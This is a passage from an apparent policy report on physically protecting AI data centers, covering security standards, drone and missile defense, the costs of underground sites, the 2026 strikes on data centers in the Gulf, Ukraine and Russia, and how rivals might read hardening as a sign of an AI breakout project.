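American policy has moved toward the higher levels. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for "new technical standards for high-security AI data centers," according to ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan gave the task to the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It also called for data centers for military and intelligence use to resist attacks by "the most determined and capable nation-state actors," according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. Read literally, this would include missile attacks.

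The work that followed has been narrower. A year later, NIST published its first draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson 2026), and took comments until late September 2026. The draft covers how people and programs gain access to the computers, how the owner manages them, and how they store data. It leaves the perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a related initiative. NIST's agenda for a July workshop (NIST 2026) lists talks on the SL5 draft, an SL3 standard from RAND and a broader framework from NIST's own AI center, so more guidance is on the way. In April, Bloomberg Government reported that the administration had not signaled any new security requirements specific to data centers.

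Industry is writing its own guidance in the meantime. The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* (2026) is meant to serve as a basis for later advice on physical security. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that physical attacks, and attacks on the systems that run a building's machinery, matter more when the adversary is a capable state. It adds that current standards rarely require enough protection against signal leaks outside classified facilities.

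The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had also pressed for a dedicated standard. Its *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends building one in phases, from current good practice to protection against advanced state attackers. It also calls for public research money, a system for companies and governments to share incident reports, and a shift away from Chinese components. The study drew on 21 experts and concentrates on threats it considers neglected: signals that leak from chips, parts tampered with before delivery, and the theft of weights. It names sabotage as a danger, but mainly sabotage by hackers or through doctored equipment. It argues that companies left alone will do too little, because a firm that loses a model does not bear all the harm to national security.

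Gladstone AI, a consultancy that advises the US government, focuses most on physical attack. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) argue that the United States may need to start work within months on a new, fully secure data center of about a gigawatt, because owners cannot add security to a finished building. In November 2024 they toured a large data center with former special forces operators. They concluded from the operators' estimates that an attack costing less than $30,000 could put a $2 billion facility out of action, and the center's head of security expected repairs to take at least six months. The published version omits the attack method. One operator thought that simple, inexpensive additions would block the cheapest versions of the attack.

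Outsiders cannot check these figures, because they come from interviews and Harris and Harris redacted much of the detail. But the figures make it plausible that the first money spent on physical protection buys the most security. Harris and Harris want security good enough that only an identifiable state could defeat it, so that the United States could credibly threaten to retaliate. They do not claim that anyone can build an impenetrable facility.

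Their secure site is also meant for a project that could give the United States a decisive and possibly permanent advantage, and they want to combine that project from the start with operations to disrupt similar ones abroad. This comes close to the definition of a breakout project. A Chinese official who read the proposal would have good reason to see the site's security as more than an ordinary precaution.

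### Drones, truck bombs and power failures

Counter-drone equipment usually combines sensors that detect an approaching aircraft with some way of stopping it. Jammers cut the radio link to the pilot or confuse satellite navigation, and guns, nets and interceptor drones bring the aircraft down. Jamming works against most commercial drones but not against one that steers itself by camera or is controlled through a fiber-optic cable. Physical screens over delicate equipment are cheaper and work regardless of how the drone navigates, although a heavy charge will break them. None of this equipment can stop a ballistic missile. American law has generally reserved jamming and shooting down aircraft for government agencies, so private owners there can watch for drones more easily than stop them.

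Blast-resistant construction protects against explosives brought by vehicle or carried in a bag. Because the pressure of an explosion falls quickly with distance, the most useful precaution is often a barrier that keeps vehicles far from the building. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) reports that owners also install blast-proof windows and doors that resist forced entry. John Bekisz of Guidepost, a security consultancy, said that owners had car bombs and smuggled explosives in mind, and that missile attacks had "not been the top priority." Thick walls also limit the damage from a small drone. A large missile that hit the roof directly would go through it, and the owner would have to rely on internal walls to confine the destruction to one hall.

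Spare power and cooling help against attacks that leave the computers intact but stop them from running. Data centers already have batteries to bridge the first minutes of an outage and diesel generators to take over from the grid, but supplying enough fuel is difficult at the scale of AI training. Running a gigawatt for one day takes about six million liters of diesel, or some 200 tanker trucks. Few owners would store enough for more than a few days, and many may choose to back up only part of a training site. A training program regularly saves its progress and can resume from the last saved copy, so a short power cut would lose only hours of work.

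Engineers decide how much spare equipment to install based on how often machines fail by chance. Saboteurs choose their targets, and a determined one will try to disable the spare along with the original. Backup systems therefore protect well against accidents and single acts of sabotage, somewhat against a drone that hits one generator, and very little against a large strike.

### Dispersal and air defense

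An owner can also accept losing a building and make sure that no single building matters too much. This works well for ordinary cloud services. Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones that the cheapest way to protect data is to keep copies in different regions. If an attacker destroys one site, customers switch to another.

Dispersal is less suitable for training because, although copies of the weights survive an attack, the chips in a training run must keep exchanging results. Splitting the work among ten distant sites would force an attacker to hit many targets instead of one, but it would require expensive links, and each additional site would need its own guards, vetted staff and secure equipment. Dispersal is an owner's best above-ground protection against missiles, but it makes theft and infiltration easier.

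The SL5 draft shows how sharply protection against spies can conflict with protection against missiles. Each set of computers with direct access to the weights must stay within a single facility and may send out only a limited amount of data. Larger transfers must be physically carried on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues concede that training across several sites may be infeasible under these limits. As a speculative alternative, they suggest having couriers carry updates between sites once a day. They list the security of long-distance links as an open question, and until someone answers it, an owner will have trouble protecting the same training run well against both threats.

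Air defense tries to stop the missile itself. Short-range guns and missiles can stop drones and cruise missiles, and systems such as the American Patriot can intercept some ballistic missiles. Ukraine has also used Patriots to shoot down Russian Kinzhals, which Russia describes as hypersonic, so Hendrycks and colleagues go a little too far in ruling out any current defense against hypersonic missiles. But a Patriot battery protects a limited area and holds only so many interceptors, and a determined attacker can fire more missiles than the defender can stop.

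Interceptor supply and government control limit missile defense of data centers more than money does. A new Patriot battery with its missiles costs roughly $1 billion, a small fraction of the $32 billion for a site like Stargate Abilene. But interceptors are scarce, and armed forces want them for bases and cities. Companies also cannot buy a Patriot system themselves, so a government must decide whether to deploy one. Jesse Marks, in an essay that Jones cites, argues that the Gulf states should treat data centers like oil refineries and desalination plants, which are just as vulnerable to ballistic missiles and which those states have long defended. Extending an existing defense costs much less than creating one for an isolated desert site.

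### What burial would cost

Burial is the only measure that might let a data center survive a direct hit from a large missile. A concrete shelter just under the surface would stop drones, fragments and many ordinary warheads. Bombs designed to destroy bunkers go deeper, so an owner that feared a great power's air force would want tens of meters of rock overhead.

Hendrycks and colleagues think burying a data center would fail anyway. They expect construction to take three to five times as long as for a standard data center and to cost several hundred billion dollars in total. They also say it would be hard to cool the world's largest supercomputer underground and to make room later for ten times as many chips. Insiders and hackers could still get at a buried machine, and before it was switched on, rivals could sabotage it during the long construction or threaten other things its owner values.

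Published prices suggest that the shelter itself would cost much less than this implies. Larry Hall, whose Kansas company sells bunkers, told Jones that a new underground data center built to withstand nuclear attack costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, twice as much as a new building above ground. A gigawatt campus might have four million square feet of building space, about what Abilene's developer has announced for a site with slightly more than a gigawatt of capacity. At Hall's prices, burying all of it would cost $8 billion instead of $4 billion. Chips and other equipment account for most of the cost of an AI data center, so the extra $4 billion would add perhaps an eighth to the total.

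The paper's total of several hundred billion dollars includes the project's other spending as well as burial, and it makes most sense for a future supercomputer many times larger than any now running. Abilene's costs work out at roughly $30 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, a ten-gigawatt site would cost $300 billion to $400 billion before the cost of burial, so we can infer little from the paper's total about how much burial adds.

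Hall's figures are probably too low. He sells bunkers, most of his clients want less space than an average data center, and his price leaves out energy, cooling and servers. A shelter in easy ground also costs much less than caverns deep in rock. He estimates that an underground data center takes more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years above ground. That increase is well short of the three to five times in the MAIM paper, which gives no engineering estimate to support its range. For a gigawatt data center in deep rock, the true figure could be closer to the paper's than to his.

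Underground data centers already work on a smaller scale. In 2018 the Chinese internet company Tencent opened one in tunnels it had dug into a hill in Guizhou province, with about 30,000 square meters of floor and room planned for 300,000 servers. A main purpose was to keep important data safe. At a few hundred watts each, 300,000 ordinary servers would use around 100 megawatts, a tenth of what the largest AI sites now need. Norway's Lefdal Mine Datacenter occupies a former mineral mine, so its developers did not have to excavate the space. It has some 120,000 square meters of floor and a planned capacity of about 200 megawatts, and it cools its machines with cold water from a fjord. Many smaller centers occupy old military bunkers, and the United Arab Emirates reportedly plans to bury some of its new facilities.

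Putting four million square feet underground would take about 12 times the floor space of Tencent's tunnels, or three times that of the Norwegian mine. Burying only the chips would take far less. At more than 100 kilowatts per rack, a gigawatt fits into fewer than 10,000 racks, which would occupy less than 50,000 square meters, allowing five square meters for each rack, including the aisles. Offices, generators and much of the electrical equipment could stay on the surface. Dense AI hardware has made burial more practical in this respect than it was for older computers.

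Delay is a more serious objection to building underground than expense. If the capacity of the largest AI site kept doubling every ten months, it would grow about fivefold during a two-year project above ground and about twelvefold during a three-year project below it. Each extra year of construction would more than halve a buried cluster's capacity relative to its competitors', and the owner could not easily enlarge the caverns to catch up. That may be reason enough for a state trying to win a race to stay on the surface. The objection would weaken if growth slowed, since an owner could then expect a cavern to remain useful for longer.

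Any large data center can be sabotaged during construction, but building underground increases the risk. Digging takes longer than building on the surface and requires more contractors, which gives a foreign intelligence service more chances to place a recruit or a tampered component. Once open, an underground data center is also no safer from its own employees than one above ground.

Burial is cheap if the goal is only to protect a finished model. The weights fit on a handful of storage devices, and Jones reports that Hall priced an existing 54,000-square-foot bunker, far larger than the task requires, at $45 million. If a missile destroyed the data center, the buried copy would survive. That copy would need to be guarded as carefully as the original, because poorly protected extra copies are one of the ways thieves obtain weights, according to RAND.

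### Getting a gigawatt of heat out of the ground

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so a data center whose chips run on one gigawatt must continuously remove about one gigawatt of heat, wherever it is. Building it under rock shields it from missiles but also traps this heat.

Water can carry the heat to the surface. Warming one kilogram of water by one degree Celsius takes about 4,200 joules, and a gigawatt is a billion joules per second. If the water enters the halls cool and leaves them 10 degrees warmer, the flow has to be:

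1,000,000,000 ÷ (4,200 × 10) ≈ 24,000 kilograms per second

That is about 24 cubic meters per second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in less than two minutes. At ordinary pumping speeds, the flow needs a pipe about three and a half meters across and a second one for the return. Letting the water warm by 20 degrees would halve the flow but would not change the amount of heat.

At the surface, the heat has to pass into the air or a body of water. For a gigawatt of heat, cooling towers would evaporate about 400 liters of water per second, or 35,000 cubic meters a day. Dry coolers avoid this water use by blowing air over radiators, but they have to move more than 80,000 cubic meters of air per second if the air warms by 10 degrees. At five meters per second, that much air needs openings totaling more than two soccer fields in area, so an owner cannot hide the radiators in the caverns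 and ventilate them through a few narrow shafts. A river, lake or sea could take the heat instead, but the site would then have large intakes and a plume of warm water that shows up in infrared images.

An underground reservoir can absorb some of a data center's heat during an attack, and military bunkers that use little power can rely on one for a while. To absorb one day's heat from a gigawatt site while warming by 30 degrees, a reservoir would have to hold about 690,000 cubic meters of water, or some 275 Olympic pools. A reservoir could keep the site running through a few hours of bombardment, but not through a training run that takes months.

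Getting electricity into the site raises a similar problem. A gigawatt usually arrives over several high-voltage lines and passes through a substation, where large transformers lower the voltage. The owner can bury the last stretch of cable at extra cost, but the lines farther out still run on towers across open country. A dedicated gas plant needs a pipeline, a lot of air, an outlet for its exhaust and its own cooling. A nuclear reactor could in principle go underground, but it would produce about twice as much waste heat as electricity, on top of the heat from the chips.

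A buried gigawatt data center would still have a large installation of coolers, power lines and a substation above ground. Satellites could photograph this equipment much as they do at any other site, and an attacker could target it.

However, damage to surface equipment would leave the halls and most of the owner's investment intact under the rock, since chips that lose their cooling shut themselves off before they melt. An owner with spare coolers and transformers in storage might restart within weeks. Without spares, restarting could take much longer. Harris and Harris found that many critical data center components are on back order for years.

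## Attacks on data centers in 2026 and how owners responded

Iran, Russia and Ukraine all attacked data centers from the air in 2026, during wars that were already under way. None of them was trying to stop a breakout project, and no nuclear power struck a data center on another nuclear power's territory. We can therefore learn little from these attacks about whether a government would start a war over AI, but more about how data centers fail under attack and what their owners do afterward.

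### Iran's strikes on Amazon

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Gulf states that host American forces. On March 1, Iranian drones damaged three data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as apparently the first deliberate air attack on data centers in any conflict.

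CRN's *Drone Strikes Hit AWS Data Centers 'Due To' Middle East Conflict* quotes Amazon as saying that drones struck two of its buildings in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) directly and that another landed close enough to a building in Bahrain to damage it. The strikes damaged the structures and cut the power supply, and the water used to fight the fires did further damage. In one UAE building, the water rose to more than an inch, and more than a dozen racks of servers that Amazon rents to customers stopped working. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Kahn quotes, pointed out that knocking out some of the chillers can take a whole data center offline, so an attacker does not need to reach the server halls.

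Amazon had planned for the loss of a building. It divides each of its regions into availability zones, groups of data centers with separate power and network connections, close enough together to exchange data quickly. The UAE and Bahrain regions have three zones each. Amazon's main storage service keeps copies of data in at least three zones and can survive the loss of any one (webhosting.today, 2026). The service worked normally after the first Emirati zone lost power, but when a second zone failed, customers' attempts to store and retrieve data began to fail at high rates.

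This design works well if zones fail independently, as they usually do in a fire or a power cut. In a war, an attacker that can reach one zone can usually reach its neighbors on the same day. Customers therefore needed copies in another part of the world. By March 3, Amazon was urging all customers with workloads in the Middle East to move them to the United States, Europe or the Asia-Pacific.

Amazon announced on September 15 that it could not recover data stored only in its Bahrain region or only in one of the three Emirati zones, Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*. A second Bahraini zone had failed in April, which took the whole region offline. The company acknowledged that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand" (AZ stands for availability zone), according to The Times of Israel's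 *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Most customers had left Bahrain by the time of the announcement. Amazon was still replacing equipment in the UAE and promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027.

For an AI developer with copies of its model weights elsewhere, the lost time would matter more than the lost data. Amazon's cloud region in the United Arab Emirates was still not fully working more than six months after two direct hits. That is consistent with the repair estimate Harris and Harris collected, and longer than the delay Zvi Mowshowitz expected from sabotage. But Amazon was working in a war zone, and repairs might have been faster in peacetime.

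Iran changed its explanation for the attacks as the war went on. In March the Fars News Agency said that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site to identify such centers' role in the enemy's military and intelligence work. This stated purpose is odd, because a strike reveals little about what a data center's computers do. Amazon also said that the drone in Bahrain landed near the building rather than on it. Still, it was reasonable to suspect that the centers supported military work. Kahn notes that the American military runs some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's model Claude for certain intelligence tasks. AWS declined to comment on the Iranian claim, and it is unknown whether the strikes interrupted any military computing.

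Iran's Revolutionary Guards later gave other reasons for their attacks. They claimed another strike on Amazon in Bahrain as retaliation for assassinations and threatened American technology companies with worse if the killings continued, according to Ynet News' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*. On July 21 they claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Capacity reports that they called this a response to an American attack on Darkhovin, the site of an unfinished nuclear power plant.

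It is unclear whether the July missiles hit any Amazon property. Bahrain said its air defenses had intercepted the attack, and International Business Times' *Iran Claims Cruise Missile Strike Amazon Data Infrastructure In Bahrain* (2026) found no confirmation from Amazon or American officials of any damage. Amazon's Bahrain cloud region had been offline since April, so a successful strike would have interrupted very little.

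Only the March explanation concerned what the computers did. The later ones concerned Amazon's buildings as valuable American property within range of attack. Vogt and Kollars expected hostile states to treat data centers this way. None of the explanations mentioned the development of more powerful AI.

### Russia and Ukraine

Russia struck a series of Ukrainian data centers from September 2026. CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026) lists sites in Kyiv belonging to De Novo, Vodafone and Omega Telecom, among others, and a bank's data center hit in early October. The Russian Defense Ministry said these sites processed intelligence for the Ukrainian armed forces or supplied them with fast internet connections. CNews repeats the ministry's claims without independent evidence. In the most recent attack it describes, drones hit a data center in Dnipro on the night of December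 2. The ministry said this center helped Ukraine handle reconnaissance data and satellite images. The extent of the damage was not known.

Some of the Ukrainian owners were better prepared than Amazon's customers in Bahrain. On September 23, Russia destroyed the Kyiv data center of MiroHost, a web hosting company, while its staff were in a shelter elsewhere. *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that only about one customer in 20 suffered any disruption, because MiroHost had reserved computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia in case of an attack. Russia was not attacking those countries, whereas extra buildings elsewhere in Kyiv would have been exposed to the same raids.

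In October Ukraine attacked three data centers belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. The first attack, on October 8, hit a data center in the town of Sasovo, southeast of Moscow. Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026) reported that it caused a fire and completely halted operations but injured no one. The next day drones hit a site in the Kaluga region and disabled several of its modules. That site is the largest data center in Russia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. Its capacity of 63 megawatts is about one-sixteenth of what Amazon and Anthropic have at New Carlisle. The third strike, on October 10 or 11, hit a data center in Vladimir.

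Ukraine probably meant to hit Yandex's data center in Sasovo, since two more strikes on Yandex followed within days. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* noted that the site used to belong to a machine-tool factory that supplies defense companies, and that Ukraine may have been aiming at the factory. The same article reported that Russia had damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies since September 23. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Connor Martin describes the Yandex strikes as retaliation for those attacks.

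The strikes disrupted much of Russian daily life, including payments, email and navigation. Yandex has five large data centers. UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* cites a source familiar with Yandex's systems who said the company could cope with losing one, but that losing two would cause serious problems and losing three could endanger its core services. The company's cloud business later admitted that 2.84 percent of its customers' data could not be recovered.

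The effect on Russia's capacity to train AI is less certain. Yandex trained its language models on three supercomputers, two in Sasovo and one in Vladimir. In mid-October the independent Russian outlet T-invariant concluded from interviews with computing specialists that all three had probably suffered serious damage (republished by Meduza as *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development*, 2026). The cooling systems used outside air, which could have carried soot into the electronics. Cleaning the machines might take months, and replacing ruined Nvidia chips, which sanctions keep Russia from buying openly, might take years.

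On October 26, Yandex said that none of the supercomputers had been damaged. In The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026), the company said it had moved them to more secure locations and would use them again once they were back online. Yandex knows the condition of its machines better than outside specialists do, but it also has good reason to reassure investors and deny Ukraine a success. Even by its own account, the strikes stopped work on the supercomputers for more than two weeks.

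The three supercomputers were small by current standards. Centrum.cz's *Úder dronů na ruská datová centra* gives their performance as 29.4, 20.0 and 20.6 petaflops, or about 70 in total (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second). An Nvidia H100 chip reaches about 0.067 petaflops on the same kind of high-precision arithmetic, so together they match roughly 1,000 H100s, about a hundredth of the number Grok 4 needed. Martin expects the attacks to have minimal effect on the global AI race, in which Russia is years behind the United States and China.

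The week after the Yandex strikes, Ukraine hit a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building. The amount of damage is unclear, and the attack could not have removed any computing capacity Russia was already using. It is the closest of these cases to a preventive strike because its physical effect was to delay future computing. But Ukraine was apparently retaliating for Russia's attacks, and Sberbank was not about to gain a decisive lead in AI.

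Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, struck data centers in Russia, which has thousands. Russia continued to attack Ukrainian data centers with conventional weapons. Russia's response shows that a nuclear power can lose data centers without using its nuclear forces. But by October Ukraine had been fighting Russia for more than four years and had hit many refineries and ports, so the strikes on data centers changed little. A surprise American strike on a Russian data center, or a Chinese strike on one in Texas, would instead start a war between nuclear powers.

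### How companies, insurers and governments responded

After the attacks, companies moved data and rewrote contracts faster than they changed buildings. Yandex turned on backups by default for all new virtual machines (rented computers that exist only as software). Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* reports that the company also opened a new availability zone at an undisclosed location. UA.News reports that Yandex changed its user agreement to exclude liability for drone attacks.

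Yandex's decision to move the supercomputers is more unusual. Martin lists immobility as one of the main weaknesses of data centers, and a gigawatt data center cannot be moved. But its chips can be, if the owner has another site with enough power and cooling. Yandex could find room for the equivalent of about 1,000 modern chips within weeks, but the owner of several hundred thousand would probably find no empty site large enough. An outsider who didn't know about the drones might have wondered why a company was moving its AI-training machines to protected sites and keeping the location of a new data center secret.

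In Ukraine, owners are moving some digital infrastructure underground. In the Gulf, investors' first reaction was milder, and Amazon's share price rose. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026), published less than three weeks after the March strikes, noted that the war had affected only a handful of the region's 233 data centers. Analysts expected customers to store copies of their data in more places, which would benefit European data centers and bring cloud companies more revenue.

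The economics of building new sites suffered more. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) compares the returns on data centers in the UAE and the United States, assuming a six-month construction delay, a 10 percent rise in building costs other than computer equipment, and annual war insurance at 0.5 percent of the investment. Under these fairly cautious assumptions, building in the UAE becomes less profitable than building in the United States. The insurance alone would cost $150 million a year on a $30 billion project.

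The American government responded by making it easier for the UAE to buy AI chips. A Commerce Department rule published on July 14 lifted most of the export restrictions on the country and put it in the same category as long-standing NATO allies. Just Security argues that this will encourage companies to build critical infrastructure within easy range of Iranian drones and missiles. Martin reports that in October Iran's security chief threatened to attack data centers and undersea cables in the Gulf if the fighting resumed.

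Governments also had to decide whether to defend data centers. In March Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official, suggested that building more of them in the Middle East might mean providing missile defense. Brookings warned in August that hardening may fail against a sustained swarm of cheap drones or an attack on the power supply. By then Emirati officials were rethinking the region's largest data center project.

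### The Abu Dhabi campus

The UAE announced its plan for a joint AI campus with American companies in May 2025, during President Trump's visit. The campus was to cover ten square miles of Abu Dhabi and use five gigawatts, about five times the computing power of today's largest site. The developer is G42, an AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. The first phase is a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, which involves OpenAI and is expected to cost $30 billion. Its first 200 megawatts were due to start operating in 2026.

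About a month after its attacks on Amazon, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta, Nvidia and other American companies as possible military targets in the Gulf. In April its armed forces warned in a video that Stargate UAE could be next. The video included a purported map of the construction site, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* later noted that the threatened attack had not taken place.

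The site's location had not been public. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a September 11 Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites two people familiar with the project who confirmed that it is near Al Dhafra Air Base, on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi. The base hosts American troops, and Iran has targeted it during the war. Although the campus was in the desert, it was close enough to the base that a missile aimed there might miss and hit the campus.

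Reuters spoke to six people familiar with the plans, including an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. None of them agreed to be named. They said that officials had begun reviewing the country's AI infrastructure soon after Iran's first attacks on the Gulf, and they described several changes:

| Reported change | Anonymous sources |
|---|---|
| A network of data centers across the UAE instead of a single campus | Four, who called it likely |
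| Air defenses, and some facilities underground | Four, who said officials were considering them |
| Interceptors for drones and missiles, and jamming equipment, as part of the redesign | Three |
| The first phase to continue with extra protection against air attack | Two |
| The most sensitive data in facilities inside mountains | Two, who said officials were considering it |
| Blast-resistant concrete and additional backup power and cooling | One, who called these measures likely |

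G42 did not confirm any of this. It told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that its details were "subject to continuous review" to meet the security and resilience standards for such a large project. This could describe anything from minor adjustments to a complete redesign. OpenAI said only that it was making good progress with the UAE. Nvidia, Oracle, Cisco and the Emirati technology ministry did not respond. Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a final plan, or how the changes would affect cost and schedule.

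The sources' account is plausible because it comes from several people in different positions and matches what a government might sensibly do after drones damaged two data centers on its territory. But security may not be the only reason for a change. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI, which was expected to take a fifth of the capacity, had not signed a lease more than a year after the announcement. A developer without firm tenants has commercial reasons to build in smaller stages. Some of the anonymous sources may also have wanted to reassure customers by describing strong protections before anyone had approved them.

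Most of the campus would apparently stay above ground. The two people who mentioned mountain sites said that these would hold the most sensitive data, such as information the military uses. Storing government records and answering questions about them takes a small fraction of the power needed to train a frontier model, and the facilities could fit into tunnels no larger than the ones Tencent already uses in Guizhou. The UAE could therefore put its military data inside a mountain and leave its most powerful AI chips in ordinary buildings on the surface, so the plan for mountain sites is poor evidence that it is trying to hide a frontier project. Spreading the remaining four gigawatts across the country would also make that capacity harder to use for a single very large training run.

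### Two readings of the redesign

Western analysts treated the reported changes as common sense. Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat at the Middle East Institute in Washington, told Reuters that hardening critical infrastructure was "vitally necessary." He expected every country in the region to look for ways to reduce the danger and reassure partners and investors. On this view, the air defenses are part of what these countries offer companies, which will not put billions of dollars' worth of chips in a place Iran has threatened to bomb unless somebody protects them.

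*Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* (Tehran Times, 2026) presented the redesign as proof that Iran's attacks had worked. It blamed the UAE for building a valuable site beside an American base, and stressed that each dispersed site would need its own guards and cooling, at great expense. The article drew on the Reuters report but removed most of its uncertainty. It described what officials were considering as a settled plan, and said they were burying government data in disused mines, which Reuters had mentioned only as a practice in the United States, China and Europe.

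An English-language Iranian newspaper is better evidence of what Iran wants foreigners to believe than of what its intelligence services think. Still, an Iranian writer looking for a sinister purpose had plenty of material. The project belonged to a national security adviser, depended on advanced American chips, stood near an American air base and might soon have interceptors and underground halls. Yet neither the article nor Western commentators suggested that the UAE or the United States was protecting a bid for decisive superiority.

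Nobody had much reason to suspect another motive for the new defenses, because the attacks came before the plans for protection. The UAE also buys its best chips from the United States and depends on American companies to run the site, and Iran has no leading AI project that it might fear would fall behind. The motive would be less obvious if the United States or China announced the same changes at a site that trains frontier models when none of that country's data centers had recently been attacked.

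## How a rival could tell protection from breakout

Suppose the Chinese government announced that it would bury its largest AI training site, although nobody had attacked a Chinese data center. American analysts would have to decide whether China was merely being cautious or was planning something that other states would want to stop. The announcement would hardly help them, because China would call the move a precaution in either case. They would need to look for behavior that is much more likely in one case than in the other.

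### Signals, indices and costs

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Jervis divided the evidence that states use to judge one another into signals and indices. A signal is a statement or action, such as a diplomatic note, whose meaning depends on an understanding between sender and receiver. Dishonest governments can send signals as easily as honest ones. An index is a statement or action that observers believe is tied to the sender's actual capabilities or intentions, so it carries some evidence of its own. G42 sent a signal when it told Reuters that work on the Abu Dhabi campus was progressing as planned. The chillers beside a computer hall are an index of how much power the computers can use, because the computers could not run without them.

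As Jervis pointed out, governments can manipulate indices too, once they know which ones their rivals watch. An owner that expects foreign analysts to look for blast walls can leave the walls out. An action is better evidence if it is harder for a deceptive owner to take than for an honest one. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) develops this idea using an employer that cannot see how able its applicants are. A degree can reveal their ability even if the courses teach nothing useful, but only if less able people find it harder to earn.

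James Fearon applied the argument to diplomacy in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). A government can make a threat believable by taking an expensive step in advance, such as mobilizing troops, or by committing itself so publicly that backing down would hurt it at home. Either action is informative only if a bluffing government would find the expense or political risk too great. Economists call such an action a costly signal, although it is closer to what Jervis called an index.

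A rival cannot infer intent from a security measure's high price alone. If a cautious company and a breakout project would both pay for the same wall, seeing it does not help the rival tell them apart. The rival has to consider what each kind of owner would gain and lose from the measure.

A rival can learn little from remote siting, since cheap power draws commercial developers to the countryside anyway, or from fences, guards and background checks, which nearly every owner has. The strictest protection of model weights slows the staff down, so a rival can infer that an owner who adopts it considers its model valuable. But the SL5 Task Force wants AI companies in general to prepare for that level of protection, and a company could do so simply to prevent theft of a product. Buying anti-drone equipment revealed more before Iran's attacks on Amazon than it does now.

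Companies cannot buy defenses against ballistic missiles, so Patriot launchers beside a data center show that a government considers the site important. They do not show that it plans to seek dominance, since it might defend a refinery for the same reason. Spreading computing across many sites is mild evidence against a plan for breakout, because it suits ordinary cloud services better than one enormous training run.

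Burial is the most informative of these measures. A commercial owner can insure a building and keep copies of its data elsewhere, so it gains little from a cavern, which delays opening by a year or more. A breakout project would lose its lead if a missile hit at the wrong moment, and insurance couldn't restore it. Even so, many breakout projects would probably stay on the surface to avoid the delay.

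### An example with invented numbers

A likelihood ratio shows how far an observation should move an opinion. All the numbers in this example are invented. An analyst initially puts the chance that a data center serves a breakout at 5 percent. That is equivalent to picking one at random from 2,000 data centers, of which 100 serve a breakout and 1,900 are commercial. Suppose that 90 percent of the breakout sites and 60 percent of the commercial ones are remote, and that 30 percent of the breakout sites but only 1 percent of the commercial ones are underground.

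| What the analyst sees | Breakout sites that fit | Commercial sites that fit | Chance of a breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
| A remote site | 90 | 1,140 | about 7% |
| A buried site | 30 | 19 | about 61% |
| A buried site, after attacks have led 10% of commercial owners to bury | 30 | 190 | about 14% |

Remoteness has a likelihood ratio of 90 to 60, or 1.5, so it barely changes the estimate. Burial has a ratio of 30 at first. Multiplying prior odds of 5 to 95 by 30 gives 150 to 95, or a 61 percent chance of breakout. After the attacks, the ratio for burial falls to 3 because many more innocent owners have caverns, while breakout projects behave as before.

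Building above ground does little to clear an owner of suspicion. By the same numbers, 70 breakout sites and 1,881 commercial ones are on the surface, so finding no cavern lowers the estimated chance that a site is meant for breakout only from 5 percent to about 3.6 percent.

An analyst's conclusion depends as much on the starting estimate as on the photograph. An analyst who began at 1 percent would think a buried site 23 percent likely to serve a breakout, while one who began at 20 percent would reach 88 percent. They could agree about every detail of the image and still give their governments opposite advice. Researchers could narrow some of the disagreement by trying to count how many commercial data centers are underground. But nobody has knowingly observed a breakout project, so the share of such projects that would be built underground is a guess.

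If a site is both remote and buried, an analyst can multiply the two ratios only if, within each group, buried sites are no more likely than others to be remote. Multiplying gives 45 and raises the estimate to about 70 percent. But developers who tunnel usually go where there are mountains, so buried sites are more likely to be remote. If every buried site in both groups is remote, remoteness adds nothing once the analyst knows the site is buried. In that case 30 breakout sites and 19 commercial ones have both features, and the estimate stays at 61 percent.

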